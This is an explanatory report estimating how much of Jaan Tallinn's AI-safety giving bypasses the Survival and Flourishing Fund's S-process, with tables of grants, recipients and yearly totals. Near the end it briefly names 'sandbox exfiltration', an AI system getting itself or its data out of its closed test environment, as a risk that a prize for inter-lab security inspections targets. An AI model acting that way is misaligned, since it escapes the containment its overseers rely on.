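# Jaan Tallinn's grants outside the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process

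## Which of Tallinn's grants fall outside the S-process?

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor, and one of the largest individual donors to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. He was a founding engineer of Skype, which eBay bought in 2005, and later made more money from technology investments and cryptocurrency. According to Nathan Labenz, who moderated the *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018), Tallinn spoke at a Singularity Summit, a conference about machines that might surpass human intelligence, around 2010, soon after he finished with Skype. He became interested in the subject through the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that such machines would not share human aims unless somebody worked out how to give them those aims. Tallinn has also funded other causes, including research on longer human lives, but in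 *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* (2021) he wrote that he had always thought this less important than "civilisation's life extension". Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, judged that he had "arguably done the most" of any technology investor about the threat from AI.

Much of Tallinn's giving since 2019 has gone through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which calls itself a "virtual fund". SFF collects and evaluates applications, and donors, chiefly Tallinn, then decide where their money goes. It runs its grant rounds using the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". A grant falls outside the S-process if the recipient was chosen another way, for instance by Tallinn alone or by a small Initiative Committee that takes no applications. The two kinds of grant cannot be told apart by the account the money came from, because the same accounts can fund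 both.

### Giving before SFF

Tallinn was a donor for years before the first S-process round. He helped found and fund two early organisations, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (Estonian World, *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*, 2026). Much of the later money went to the United States. Asked why by a reader of *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025), Tallinn answered that the US had more options and that there was some path-dependency, because when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more in Oxford, so he found collaborators there.

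One collaborator was Andrew Critch, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports work on risks to human survival. Tallinn donated to BERI, which granted the money to others. BERI later decided to hand off this grantmaking, and in 2019 it made a grant of about $2 million to start SFF, which Critch set up with Tallinn's support. SFF's first money therefore came from Tallinn through BERI, so adding his donations to BERI to SFF's grants would count some of the money twice.

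### What a round involves

The details change from round to round, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), announcing the results for the second half of 2023, describe much the same steps:

1. An organisation applies. The same form asks for a Speculation Grant, a faster grant that one person can approve before the round ends. In the 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who have won one.
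2. A panel of "recommenders" (six in late 2023, twelve in 2025) evaluates the applications. For each one, a recommender draws up a marginal value function, which is a curve for how much good the next dollar would do given how many dollars the applicant already has. The recommenders then argue about the applications and revise their curves.
3. Tallinn, as the funder, sets similar curves for the recommenders themselves, to fix how far he wants to defer to each.
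4. An algorithm takes the recommenders in turn and allocates money according to each one's curves, over and over, until it has a table of amounts.
5. Tallinn can make final adjustments, and SFF publishes the result.

Taking turns, unlike averaging, lets an applicant whom one recommender loves do better than one whom everybody finds acceptable. Recommenders can object publicly, and SFF marks the grant with an asterisk for each objection. In 2025, the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio received a $667,000 recommendation with two asterisks.

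When a grant is made outside the S-process, nobody has to compare the recipient with a hundred other applicants competing for the same money, and there is no published place for an evaluator to dissent. SFF's rules still allow funders to make grants that the process did not endorse, saying they "need not be limited by the outputs of the S-Process".

### Who decides and who pays

The main source of confusion is the donor-advised fund (DAF), an account at a public charity known as the sponsoring organisation, or sponsor. The donor gives money to the sponsor irrevocably, and a US taxpayer can claim the deduction at that point, even if the money stays in the account for years. The donor, or an adviser the donor appoints, later recommends grants from the account. Under US law the sponsor owns and controls the money, so the sponsor legally decides and the donor can only advise. In practice sponsors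 seldom refuse a recommendation for an eligible charity. They have good reason to refuse DAF grants to individuals, or to companies whose spending they do not supervise, because US law charges the sponsor a 20 percent tax on such grants.

SFF keeps a DAF under its own name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and occasionally uses other DAFs. Initiative Committee grants, and occasionally others, go through Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF's software and operations.

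A DAF is a means of payment, so a grant paid from one may or may not have been decided through the S-process. LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, received $430,000 through the first S-process round of 2020, of which $290,000 came from SFF's DAF, $110,000 from Tallinn and $30,000 from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. For the next round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists SFF as a separate funder alongside Tallinn and McCaleb. But if a donor recommends a DAF grant to a favourite charity with no panel or application, that grant is outside the S-process, even though the same account may also pay for S-process rounds.

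After 2020, the source column in SFF's list of grants shows Tallinn's name instead of "SFF DAF". But in 2025 the DAF, funded by Tallinn's donations, was still the main channel for Speculation Grants. The column therefore indicates whose money funded a grant but does not reliably show which account it came from.

SFF also lists a "receiving charity" for most grants. The name is often unfamiliar because many small projects have no charitable status of their own, so a sponsoring charity takes the payment on their behalf. Grants to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, went for years to the Center for Applied Rationality, and grants to AI Impacts, a research group, go to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

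### The routes outside the rounds

The clearest case is a direct gift of $1,000,000 that Tallinn made in 2023 to the physicist Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), before that half-year's S-process round had finished. The round then recommended $223,000, less than a quarter of that amount. The Survival and Flourishing Fund explained that Tallinn had awarded the $1,000,000 "unilaterally" and that it included the $223,000, so MIT was to receive $1,000,000 in total.

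Tallinn can also recommend a grant from a donor-advised fund (DAF) on his own judgement. Legally, this differs from a direct gift because the fund's sponsor makes the final decision, but he picks the recipient in almost the same way.

The Initiative Committee is the most organised of these routes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* introduced it in 2024 as a process that would run in parallel with at least one round. Its members, including Tallinn, think of a project or choose a group to support, and then approach the recipient. They do not want proposals, so the Fund directs people with ideas to the S-process, or otherwise to an email address it describes as "by-default unresponsive".

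SFF has published 28 of the committee's grants, all from 2024. They include money for people and companies that a DAF could not easily pay, such as an unconditional gift of $200,000 to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, and SFC is the more practical channel for these. The committee's table lists a "receiving entity" where SFF's main list has a "receiving charity". The main list also includes the committee's grants, placed between the rounds and distinguished only by the label "Initiative Committee 2024". A total of that list therefore includes both the committee's $1.3 million for the Center for AI Safety in 2024 and the $1,146,000 that the same charity won in that year's round.

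### Speculation Grants and Lightspeed Grants

Speculation Grants belong with the S-process rounds, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* describes them as "Expedited grants outside of S-Process", because a round evaluates each one afterwards and deducts it from what the organisation would otherwise get. If an organisation has received a Speculation Grant of *Y* dollars and the round recommends *Z*, SFF recommends a further max(0, *Z* − *Y*), so the total is whichever of *Y* and *Z* is larger.

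In 2025, for example, the AI Policy Institute already had $200,000 when it was recommended $1,635,000 in the round, so it was due another $1,435,000. The Secure AI Project already had $520,000, more than the $383,000 it was recommended, so it kept the $520,000 and got no more. Only the excess, $137,000 in that case, was not recommended in the round. Across the whole 2025 round, such excesses came to $0.59 million out of an expected $34.92 million.

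The round's recommenders also judge the person who approved the grant, a review that doesn't happen with direct gifts or committee grants. About 40 "Speculators" approve these grants from budgets funded entirely by Tallinn's donations, and never receive the money themselves. In SFF's example, a Speculator starts with $200,000 and commits $50,000 to one organisation. If the next round's recommenders rate that grant as equal to $33,000 spent on the best use in the round, and Tallinn's chosen settlement budget works out to a multiplier of three, $99,000 is added back to the Speculator's budget, bringing it to $249,000. A badly rated grant would shrink the budget.

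Lightspeed Grants are harder to classify. Lightcone Infrastructure ran this programme with its own applicants and recommenders, and Tallinn was the programme's largest funder in 2023. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, its quickest awards drew on the balances of SFF's Speculators. SFF then considered Lightspeed's decisions in its own late-2023 round to avoid funding the same applicant twice, and at Tallinn's request included them in the same announcement. Of the $21.29 million announced, $9.62 million was Lightspeed's and $9.16 million was what SFF's S-process recommended. The remaining $2.51 million was the MIT gift and the portion of the Speculation Grants that exceeded the S-process recommendations. Lightspeed should be listed separately because it took applications and used a panel, unlike a private gift, and SFF's panel did not choose its grants.

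| Route | Who picks the recipient | Takes applications? | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-process round | Recommenders, then Tallinn | Yes | Inside |
| Speculation Grant | One Speculator, with a round's review afterwards | Yes | Inside, except for any excess |
| Lightspeed Grants | Lightspeed's own recommenders | Yes | Separate |
| Initiative Committee | Tallinn and the committee | No | Outside |
| Direct gift, or Tallinn's own DAF recommendation | Tallinn | No | Outside |

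### What the public records contain

Three records cover this giving, and they use different units.

Tallinn's yearly overviews for 2020 to 2024 compare each year's total of "endpoint grants" with a pledge. He doesn't formally define the term in these posts, but his remarks make it fairly clear that it means money that reaches the body doing the work. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2022) warned that the 2021 figure included $1.9 million to organisations that grant money onward, and that some of it probably should not count. The 2024 overview reports $2.0 million for administration and philanthropic software separately from the endpoint grants. By this standard, the part of Tallinn's donations to BERI that BERI passed on did not count as endpoint grants. BERI's grant to SFF did not count either, but SFF's later payment to LessWrong did.

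The line between an intermediary and a legal host is not sharp. Tallinn's examples of re-granting bodies include "PPF", apparently the Players Philanthropy Fund, but SFF's list for the same year gives that fund as the receiving charity for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which did the work itself.

Tallinn's overviews give little detail about which grants went through SFF's grant rounds. He wrote that his 2020 grants went "mostly via SFF's grant rounds", but he gave no such breakdown in the posts for 2021 and 2024. In the 2021 post, he also mentioned a substantial charitable project that he had left out of the year's figures and might report later.

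Tallinn lists his donations on the philanthropy page of his website, jaan.info. He announced the page in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020) as a statement of his giving policies and of a commitment for 2020 to 2024, and he has updated the page with each year's results. Because he maintains it himself, it can include gifts that did not involve SFF.

SFF's list is the most detailed of the three for rounds and committee grants. Each row shows the round, the source of the money, the organisation, the amount, the receiving charity and the purpose. However, the amounts are recommendations and can differ from what recipients got. MIT's row shows $223,000 instead of the $1 million it received, and the Secure AI Project's shows $383,000 instead of $520,000. Some recent rows include matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the organisation raises money elsewhere.

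The list also omits some grants and combines others. Its rows for the last round of 2019 add up to $920,000, all from the DAF, although SFF announced that the round had distributed $2.01 million. Its rows for late 2023 combine SFF's recommendations with part of Lightspeed's. For example, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, has a single entry of $370,000, which combines $164,000 from SFF's round with about $206,000 from Lightspeed's second batch of payments. A further $195,500 from Lightspeed's first batch is missing.

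Subtracting SFF's rounds from Tallinn's yearly totals gives only a rough figure for the money that went outside them. For example, SFF's totals include the full amount of a grant to the Long-Term Future Fund ($1,417,000 in late 2021), but Tallinn's may not count it at all because the fund regrants its money.

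## How much money goes this way each year?

Neither Tallinn's overviews nor SFF's announcements give a yearly total for the money that bypasses the S-process, so it has to be estimated by subtracting Tallinn's share of a year's SFF rounds from everything Tallinn reported for that year. By this estimate, the share outside the rounds was about a sixth of the total in 2021 and between a third and a little over half in 2024.

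### The pledge and the yearly totals

The yearly totals exist because of a pledge. For each year from 2020 to 2024, Tallinn promised endpoint grants (money that reaches the body doing the work) worth at least

20,000 × the year's lowest price of ether,

where ether, or ETH, is the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum network. In 2021 the lowest price was $718.11, so the commitment was 20,000 × $718.11, or about $14.4 million. The promise grew when the cryptocurrency market rose and shrank when it fell. Using the year's low made it a cautious promise, since anyone holding 20,000 ether could have sold them on any day of the year and raised at least that much.

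| Year | Lowest ETH price | Commitment | Endpoint grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $100 (implied) | about $2M (implied) | $4.3M |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4M | $22M |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9M | $23M |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8M | $44M |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42M | $51M |

For 2020, Tallinn reported only that the grants exceeded the minimum by a factor of about two, so the implied figures are based on that. The 2022 row comes from *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2023) and the 2023 row from *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2024). Tallinn met the commitment every year and gave roughly $144 million over the five years, compared with the approximately $102 million he had promised.

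The totals for 2022 and 2023 include overheads, but the $51 million for 2024 does not. Without administrative costs, the 2022 total falls to $22.9 million. Without software development and administration, the 2023 total falls from $44 million to $43.2 million, so the like-for-like rise from 2023 to 2024 was from $43.2 million to $51 million.

Tallinn's wording also changed slightly, from grants "i made" for 2021 and 2022 to grants that "my donations funded" for 2023 and 2024. The later phrase could include money that an intermediary such as Lightspeed Grants paid out, but Tallinn did not say whether it does. The underlying records are evidently scattered, since Tallinn mentioned in a comment on the 2022 overview having just spent several days writing code to combine and clean up the data.

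### Subtracting the rounds

Matching each donation on Tallinn's website against the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) list would give the exact share he donates outside the S-process. A simpler but rougher method is to subtract the grants on SFF's list that name Tallinn as the source from his total for each year. The table below uses totals without overheads where Tallinn gave them, and shows both rounds for years that had two.

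| Year | Endpoint grants | Tallinn's money in SFF rounds | Remainder | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.3M | 0.9 + 2.7 = $3.6M | $0.7M | 16% |
| 2021 | $22M | 9.5 + 8.9 = $18.4M | $3.6M | 16% |
| 2022 | $22.9M | 8.7 + 9.5 = $18.2M | $4.7M | 20% |
| 2023 | $43.2M | 20.1 + 9.6 = $29.7M | $13.5M | 31% |
| 2024 | $51M | 19.9 + 2.7 = $22.6M | $28.4M | 56% |
| All five | $143.4M | $92.5M | $50.9M | 36% |

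The second round of 2024 was a special round for flexible hardware-enabled governors (FlexHEGs), proposed devices on AI chips that would enforce agreed limits on how the chips are used. Tallinn contributed $2.7 million. The Future of Life Institute contributed another $1.0 million and the donor Blake Borgeson $0.4 million, but neither of these amounts belongs in the subtraction.

SFF's list includes 28 Initiative Committee grants for 2024, which add up to $16.6 million, or 33 percent of Tallinn's total for that year. Subtracting them from the $28.4 million remainder leaves $11.8 million with no public label. Some of that is probably direct gifts and Tallinn's own recommendations from donor-advised funds. It may also include payments left over from earlier rounds, or the large project that Tallinn left out of the 2021 count and considered reporting later. The share of the 2024 total that went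 outside the rounds could therefore be as low as 33 percent, if it was only the committee's grants, or as high as 56 percent, if it was the whole remainder.

Even the low end of the range would be a big change from 2021 and 2022. Tallinn's total rose by about $8 million between 2023 and 2024 while the amount given through the rounds fell by $7 million, so all of the growth came from outside them. The rounds alone would have met Tallinn's pledge in 2021 and 2023, but would have fallen short by less than $2 million in 2022 and by more than $19 million in 2024.

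The 2023 remainder also needs correcting for Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that awarded $9.62 million. Part of that money is already in SFF's list. The list's rows for late 2023 total $11.16 million across all funders, but SFF's own process recommended only $9.16 million, so about $2.0 million must be Lightspeed money. That leaves $7.6 million of Lightspeed's awards to subtract from the remainder.

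Tallinn's share of the $7.6 million is not known. If Tallinn paid all of it, the amount outside the rounds in 2023 drops from $13.5 million to $5.9 million, or 14 percent of the total. If Tallinn paid half, the amount is $9.7 million. The million-dollar gift to MIT and the excess Speculation Grants account for up to $2.5 million of the remainder. So 2023 may have been much more like 2022 than it appears in the table, in which case the jump in 2024 was sharper.

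### Where the subtraction can go wrong

Timing is the largest source of error. SFF dates a grant by the round that recommended it, but Tallinn's totals are for calendar years, and a grant recommended in the autumn may well be paid the following spring. Tallinn mentioned "2024 grants that were slow to disburse" when reporting on early 2025.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that Tallinn paid every second-half round from 2020 to 2023 in the following year, and everything from 2024 on time:

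- In 2021, the rounds' share becomes $2.7 million + $9.5 million = $12.2 million. The remainder jumps from $3.6 million to $9.8 million.
- In 2022 and 2023 very little changes, because the late round that moves out is about as large as the one that moves in.
- In 2024, another $9.6 million of round money moves in from late 2023, and the remainder falls from $28.4 million to $18.8 million, or 37 percent. This is only about $2 million more than the listed Initiative Committee grants.

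Grants from 2023 that were paid late could therefore explain most of the unlabelled $11.8 million. But if Tallinn paid part of the 2024 rounds in 2025, those grants are not in the $51 million, and subtracting them makes the remainder too small. Some of the committee's grants may also have gone out late, with the same effect. The actual amount for 2024 could therefore fall above or below the range.

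Regranting is a second problem because the figures for it can differ widely. In 2021, SFF's two rounds recommended $2.09 million of Tallinn's money for the Long-Term Future Fund and $0.70 million for the EA Infrastructure Fund, a total of $2.8 million for funds that pass money on to smaller projects. Tallinn counted only $1.9 million to all regranters that year, including two other bodies. One of these, Impetus Grants, which funds research on ageing, is not in SFF's list, so his money for it seems to have gone outside the rounds.

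At least $0.9 million of the 2021 recommendations is therefore missing from Tallinn's count for the year. Late payment would explain the gap, since the second round's grant to the Long-Term Future Fund alone was $1.4 million, but Tallinn may also have left out some regranted money on purpose. If regranters are excluded from both the total and the rounds, the 2021 total is $20.1 million, the rounds come to $15.6 million, and the remainder is $4.5 million, or 22 percent of the total instead of 16.

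Tallinn did not say how the totals from 2022 onwards treat regranters. In the main 2024 round, the most likely regranters are the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Manifund, which together received $1.1 million. If none of that money counted as endpoint grants, the 2024 remainder would be $29.6 million instead of $28.4 million, so regranting affects that year's figure much less than timing does.

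There are smaller errors too:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that Tallinn might not finalise a recommended grant that proves difficult or slow to arrange.
- Two of its lists can disagree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* put Longview Philanthropy down for $200,000, and the main list has $150,000.
- In 2020, another $1.1 million in the rounds came from SFF's own donor-advised fund, whose first money was originally Tallinn's. Counting it as Tallinn's brings the rounds to $4.7 million, more than the $4.3 million that Tallinn reported giving in total. For that year, the numbers support Tallinn's remark that most of the money went through the rounds, and not much else.

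Over the five years combined, $50.9 million of $143.4 million, or 36 percent, went outside the rounds. Combining the years removes most of the timing problem, because a grant that slips from 2021 to 2022 is still inside the period. Subtracting all $7.6 million of the remaining Lightspeed money lowers the outside total to $43.3 million, or 30 percent. The true share is higher if Tallinn paid much of the 2024 rounds after the year ended. About a third is a reasonable estimate for the whole period, and it is more reliable than the estimate for any single year.

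### Since 2024

No total is known for Tallinn's giving in 2025 or 2026, so the amount he gave outside the S-process can't be calculated by subtracting the S-process rounds. He posted each of the five overviews in April or May of the following year, so one for 2025 would have been due in spring 2026, but none is known. The pledge that the overviews followed up on ended with 2024.

Only a partial figure is available for 2025. In April, Tallinn reported making more than $4 million in endpoint grants in the first quarter, not counting the late payments from 2024. He did not specify the route these grants took. The 2025 round had not yet produced its recommendations, since he was still describing a pledge of at least $10 million towards it. The money was therefore probably a mix of Speculation Grants and gifts outside the rounds.

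SFF estimated that the 2025 round would allocate $10 million to $20 million, but the twelve recommenders and Tallinn settled on $34.33 million, all of it Tallinn's money. When SFF announced the results, it had distributed $6.15 million through Speculation Grants and still had $18.42 million to pay out. A further $9.71 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn called an experiment to get applicants to raise funds more widely, because SFF's money was becoming "ridiculously contested". The pledges make it harder to estimate his grants outside the S-process by subtraction, since he may pay a pledge from the 2025 round a year later or never.

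The main round of 2026 was larger again, at $63.64 million, but Tallinn shared it with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) list attributes $25.1 million in ordinary grants to Tallinn and $29.0 million to Moskovitz. It also includes $9.0 million in matching pledges. If these are all Tallinn's, Tallinn's share comes to $34.1 million, almost the same as in 2025, and the round's total is nearly double that share. SFF also planned three themed rounds for 2026, so these figures don't cover all the S-process money for that year.

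| Round | All funders | Tallinn's part | Of which matching pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $34.33M | $34.33M | $9.71M |
| 2026, main round | $63.64M | about $34.1M | $9.0M |

SFF's list has no Initiative Committee grants after 2024. The committee may still be making grants, because SFF still describes the list as covering them and warns that recent entries may be missing. In a new commitment outside the grant rounds, Survival and Flourishing Corp is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting a system in which leading AI companies inspect one another's security under independent supervision. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, plus one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5 million. He would therefore provide half of the full $20 million prize.

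## Who has received these grants, and for what?

The best-documented gifts outside the S-process are the 28 grants that the Initiative Committee made in 2024. They went to 22 recipients, in amounts from $16,000 to $4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives a purpose for each grant but does not sort them. Some would fit under more than one heading, but a rough division looks like this:

| Purpose | Recipients | Amount | Share |
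|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Mila, Epoch AI, Stanford, Topos Institute, ACM FAccT | $5.5M | 33% |
| Policy, diplomacy and public input | Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund, Collective Intelligence Project, International Dialogues on AI Safety, Institute for Security and Technology, AI Policy Institute | $4.5M | 27% |
| Infrastructure and support for other groups | Lightcone, Signal Foundation, Longview Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours | $3.6M | 22% |
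| Communication and public information | HitRecord, Rootclaim, Our World in Data | $1.9M | 11% |
| Chip governance | Saturn Data, Lightcone, Jacob Lagerros | $0.9M | 5% |
| Individuals | Zvi Mowshowitz, Haydn Belfield | $0.2M | 1% |

Most of the grants are for "general support", which means the recipient can spend the money on any of its work, so it is hard to trace a particular result to a particular grant. The recipients' later work shows what kind of activity Tallinn funded, but usually not what his money added.

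### What the committee paid for in 2024

Nearly a quarter of the money, $4 million, went to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. This is the largest entry in SFF's whole list since 2019, from any donor and by any route. The grant supports a programme called Safe AI for Humanity, and Mila may use part of it for overheads. The largest grant to a university group in that year's main S-process round was $480,000, for a laboratory at the Australian National University.

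The other research grants were smaller. Epoch AI, which measures trends such as the growth in computing power used to train AI, received $600,000. Stanford received $400,000 for Erik Brynjolfsson's work on the economics of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did. The Topos Institute, which uses a branch of mathematics called category theory to model complex systems, received $300,000 to develop CatColab, its software for building such models together, and $100,000 for general support. The committee also gave $75,000 to ACM FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

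The biggest recipients in policy were the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity, and its Action Fund, a separate political advocacy organisation. The charity received $1 million for general support and $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls on AI chips. The Action Fund received $1 million.

Some of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's policy positions are surprising for a group that Tallinn supports. In one proposal, it called for stronger reporting requirements for AI developers, but also for faster domestic chip production and offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals from high-risk AI projects. One of the stated aims was to keep America's edge in the AI race. Tallinn, by contrast, wrote in a comment on his 2023 overview that the top priority should be to "(quickly!) slow down the extinction race".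 The two positions are compatible if deterring rivals makes it easier for everyone to slow down. Tallinn's general support also doesn't show that he agrees with each proposal.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings where Chinese and Western scientists discuss the risks of advanced AI, received $500,000. The AI Policy Institute, which polls the American public about AI and promotes regulation, received $300,000.

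Another $400,000 went to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an example of the institute's work from two years later, examines a framework under which a US government body, CAISI, would have to evaluate frontier AI models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The institute therefore argued that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

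The Collective Intelligence Project, which looks for ways to give the public a say in how AI develops, received two grants of $500,000. One was for general support. The other went through RadicalxChange, another non-profit, and was for a project on global representation and AI "constitutions", the written principles developers use to shape a model's behaviour.

The $900,000 for chip governance paid for prototypes of FlexHEGs, the proposed devices on AI chips. Saturn Data, a company, received $500,000 and Lightcone $200,000. Jacob Lagerros is listed twice, each time with $100,000 paid to the same charity. These could be two instalments or a duplicate entry. If the second is a duplicate, the committee's total would be $16.5 million instead of $16.6 million.

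Tallinn also put $2.7 million into the themed S-process round for FlexHEGs, so the committee supplied about a quarter of his listed money for these devices in 2024. His money in that round went to three companies, Amodo Design, Earendil and TamperSec, while the committee's went to other groups. TamperSec received more money in the 2026 main round, for hardware that protects model weights and helps verify how AI is used. Saturn Data has no later entry in the list.

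HitRecord, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company, is probably the least obvious recipient. It is known for films and other work that people make together online. The committee gave $1.2 million in two grants to a company named HitRecord AI Safety Project LLC. That is more than twice the $520,000 recommended in the main round for the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI.

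There is no mention of AI in the other two grants for public information. Rootclaim, which received $400,000, uses probability to analyse disputed questions, such as where COVID-19 came from. Our World in Data, which received $300,000, publishes charts and data on global problems.

Of the infrastructure money, $1.72 million went to Lightcone Infrastructure for general operations. The Signal Foundation, the charity behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, received $1 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and makes its own grants, received $700,000. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, received $200,000.

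Only two grants name a person as both the recipient and the payee. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, received an unconditional gift of $200,000. He also founded the Balsa Policy Institute, which won $33,000 in the main round that year. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, received $16,000 to top up a scholarship for work on the international governance of dangerous technologies.

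### How the recipients compare with the 2024 round

The main S-process round of 2024 recommended 80 grants worth $19.9 million, compared with the committee's 28 grants worth $16.6 million. The committee's grants were typically much larger, with a median of $400,000 compared with about $165,000 in the round. Five of the committee's grants were for $1 million or more, compared with three in the round.

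Seven recipients received money from both:

| Recipient | Initiative Committee | Main 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,920,000 | $513,500 |
| Center for AI Safety | $1,300,000 | $1,146,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,000,000 | $1,621,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $700,000 | $522,000 |
| Safe AI Forum | $500,000 | $580,000 |
| Topos Institute | $400,000 | $213,000 |
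| AI Policy Institute | $300,000 | $142,000 |
| Total | $6,120,000 | $4,737,500 |

The Safe AI Forum's committee grant was the one for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Lightcone's figure includes the $200,000 for FlexHEGs.

The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund together received $5.1 million across both routes, more than Mila did. About half of that came through the round.

Lightcone depended even more on the committee. Recommenders in two 2023 rounds recommended a total of $2.14 million for it, but those in the 2024 round recommended only $513,500. The committee's $1.72 million for general support brought the 2024 total to $2.23 million, almost the same as the year before. The committee may have been making up for a poor result in the round, or the recommenders may have recommended less because they knew about the committee's grant.

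The committee gave just over half of its money, $8.7 million, to twelve recipients that have no grant from Tallinn in any round on the Survival and Flourishing Fund list, from 2019 to the main round of 2026. They include Mila, HitRecord, the Signal Foundation, Saturn Data and Rootclaim. Mila received $29,000 in the FlexHEG round, but from the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. The list shows only recommended grants, so some of the twelve may have applied unsuccessfully.

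Recommenders in earlier or later rounds also assessed a few of the same groups. The recommended grant to the AI Policy Institute rose from $142,000 in 2024 to $1,635,000 in 2025, so the later panel was even keener on it than the committee had been. Epoch AI, which was not in the 2024 round, won $104,000 from Tallinn and $542,000 from Dustin Moskovitz in 2026. But 80,000 Hours won $12,000 in the late-2023 round, far less than the $200,000 it got from the committee. These comparisons are weak evidence about the committee's judgement, because an organisation's plans and need for money can change a lot in a year.

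### Named recipients in other years

A reader commenting on Tallinn's overview listed the ten largest 2023 donations from his website. Six went to groups that appear in that year's rounds for the same work, and five of those six amounts match exactly. The other four donations were wholly or mostly outside the rounds.

| Recipient | Donation in 2023 | Recommended in a 2023 round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $2,800,000 | None |
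| Alignment Research Center, Evals Team | $1,846,000 | $3,247,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,733,000 | $1,733,000 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,327,000 | $1,327,000 |
| Manifold Markets | $1,241,000 | $1,241,000 |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $1,159,000 | $1,159,000 |
| Carnegie Mellon University, Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab | $1,000,000 | None |
| MIT, Tegmark group | $1,000,000 | $223,000 |
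| Meridian Prime | $1,000,000 | None |
| Center for AI Safety | $909,000 | $909,000 |

The largest of the ten, $2.8 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, never went through a round. The foundation supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with people and with one another, for example by negotiating without threats. It makes grants to other researchers, so some of the money may not have been an endpoint grant. Carnegie Mellon's laboratory works on the same subject, and together the two received $3.8 million from Tallinn outside the rounds in a single year. Meridian Prime's $1 million was for general support, with no project named.

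The four gifts outside the rounds come to about $5.6 million, excluding the $223,000 that the round endorsed for MIT. The lowest estimate for 2023 was $5.9 million, which would leave only $0.3 million for all the smaller gifts and the excess Speculation Grants, so the true amount was probably higher.

The Alignment Research Center team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, later the independent evaluator METR, received $1.4 million less in this donation than the round had recommended. Tallinn can't have paid the difference in one other donation that year, because a donation that large would have made the top ten. He may have paid it in smaller amounts or after the end of the year, or the plan may have changed.

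Impetus Grants, which funds research on ageing, is the only named recipient in 2021 that clearly falls outside the S-process rounds. Tallinn did not report how much he gave it, only that he gave $1.9 million in total to four regranting bodies, including Impetus Grants. Another of the four, the Long-Term Future Fund, was due $675,000 from the first round of 2021. If Tallinn paid that before the end of the year, Impetus Grants received at most about $1.2 million.

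Tallinn's overview for 2022 gives the total but doesn't name the recipients. He also didn't name the recipients of the at least $4 million he gave in early 2025.

Thanks from a recipient don't prove that Jaan Tallinn made a gift outside the rounds. One reader commented on his 2024 overview that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast, "got off the ground in significant part thanks to you". The project won $505,000 in the main round of 2024 and more in each of the next two years, so the comment may refer entirely to money from the rounds.

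### A prize for inspecting rival AI companies

Tallinn's newest commitment outside the rounds is his share of the funding for the Survival and Flourishing Corp prize for inspections between frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. The inspections are to be "Independently Supervised" and "Peer-Assisted" (ISPA). According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, they would focus on security before a model is released. The risks include a leak from the lab and "sandbox exfiltration", in which an AI system gets itself or its data out of its closed test environment.

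The size of the prize depends on other funders, because Tallinn adds matching money to his guaranteed $5 million. If they contribute *x* million dollars, where *x* is no more than 10, then

prize = 5 + *x* + *x*/2 million dollars.

If others gave $4 million, for example, Tallinn would add $2 million, bringing the prize to $11 million, including $7 million from him. Unlike the committee's grants, the prize would be paid only after someone starts the inspections, so Tallinn could end up paying nothing.

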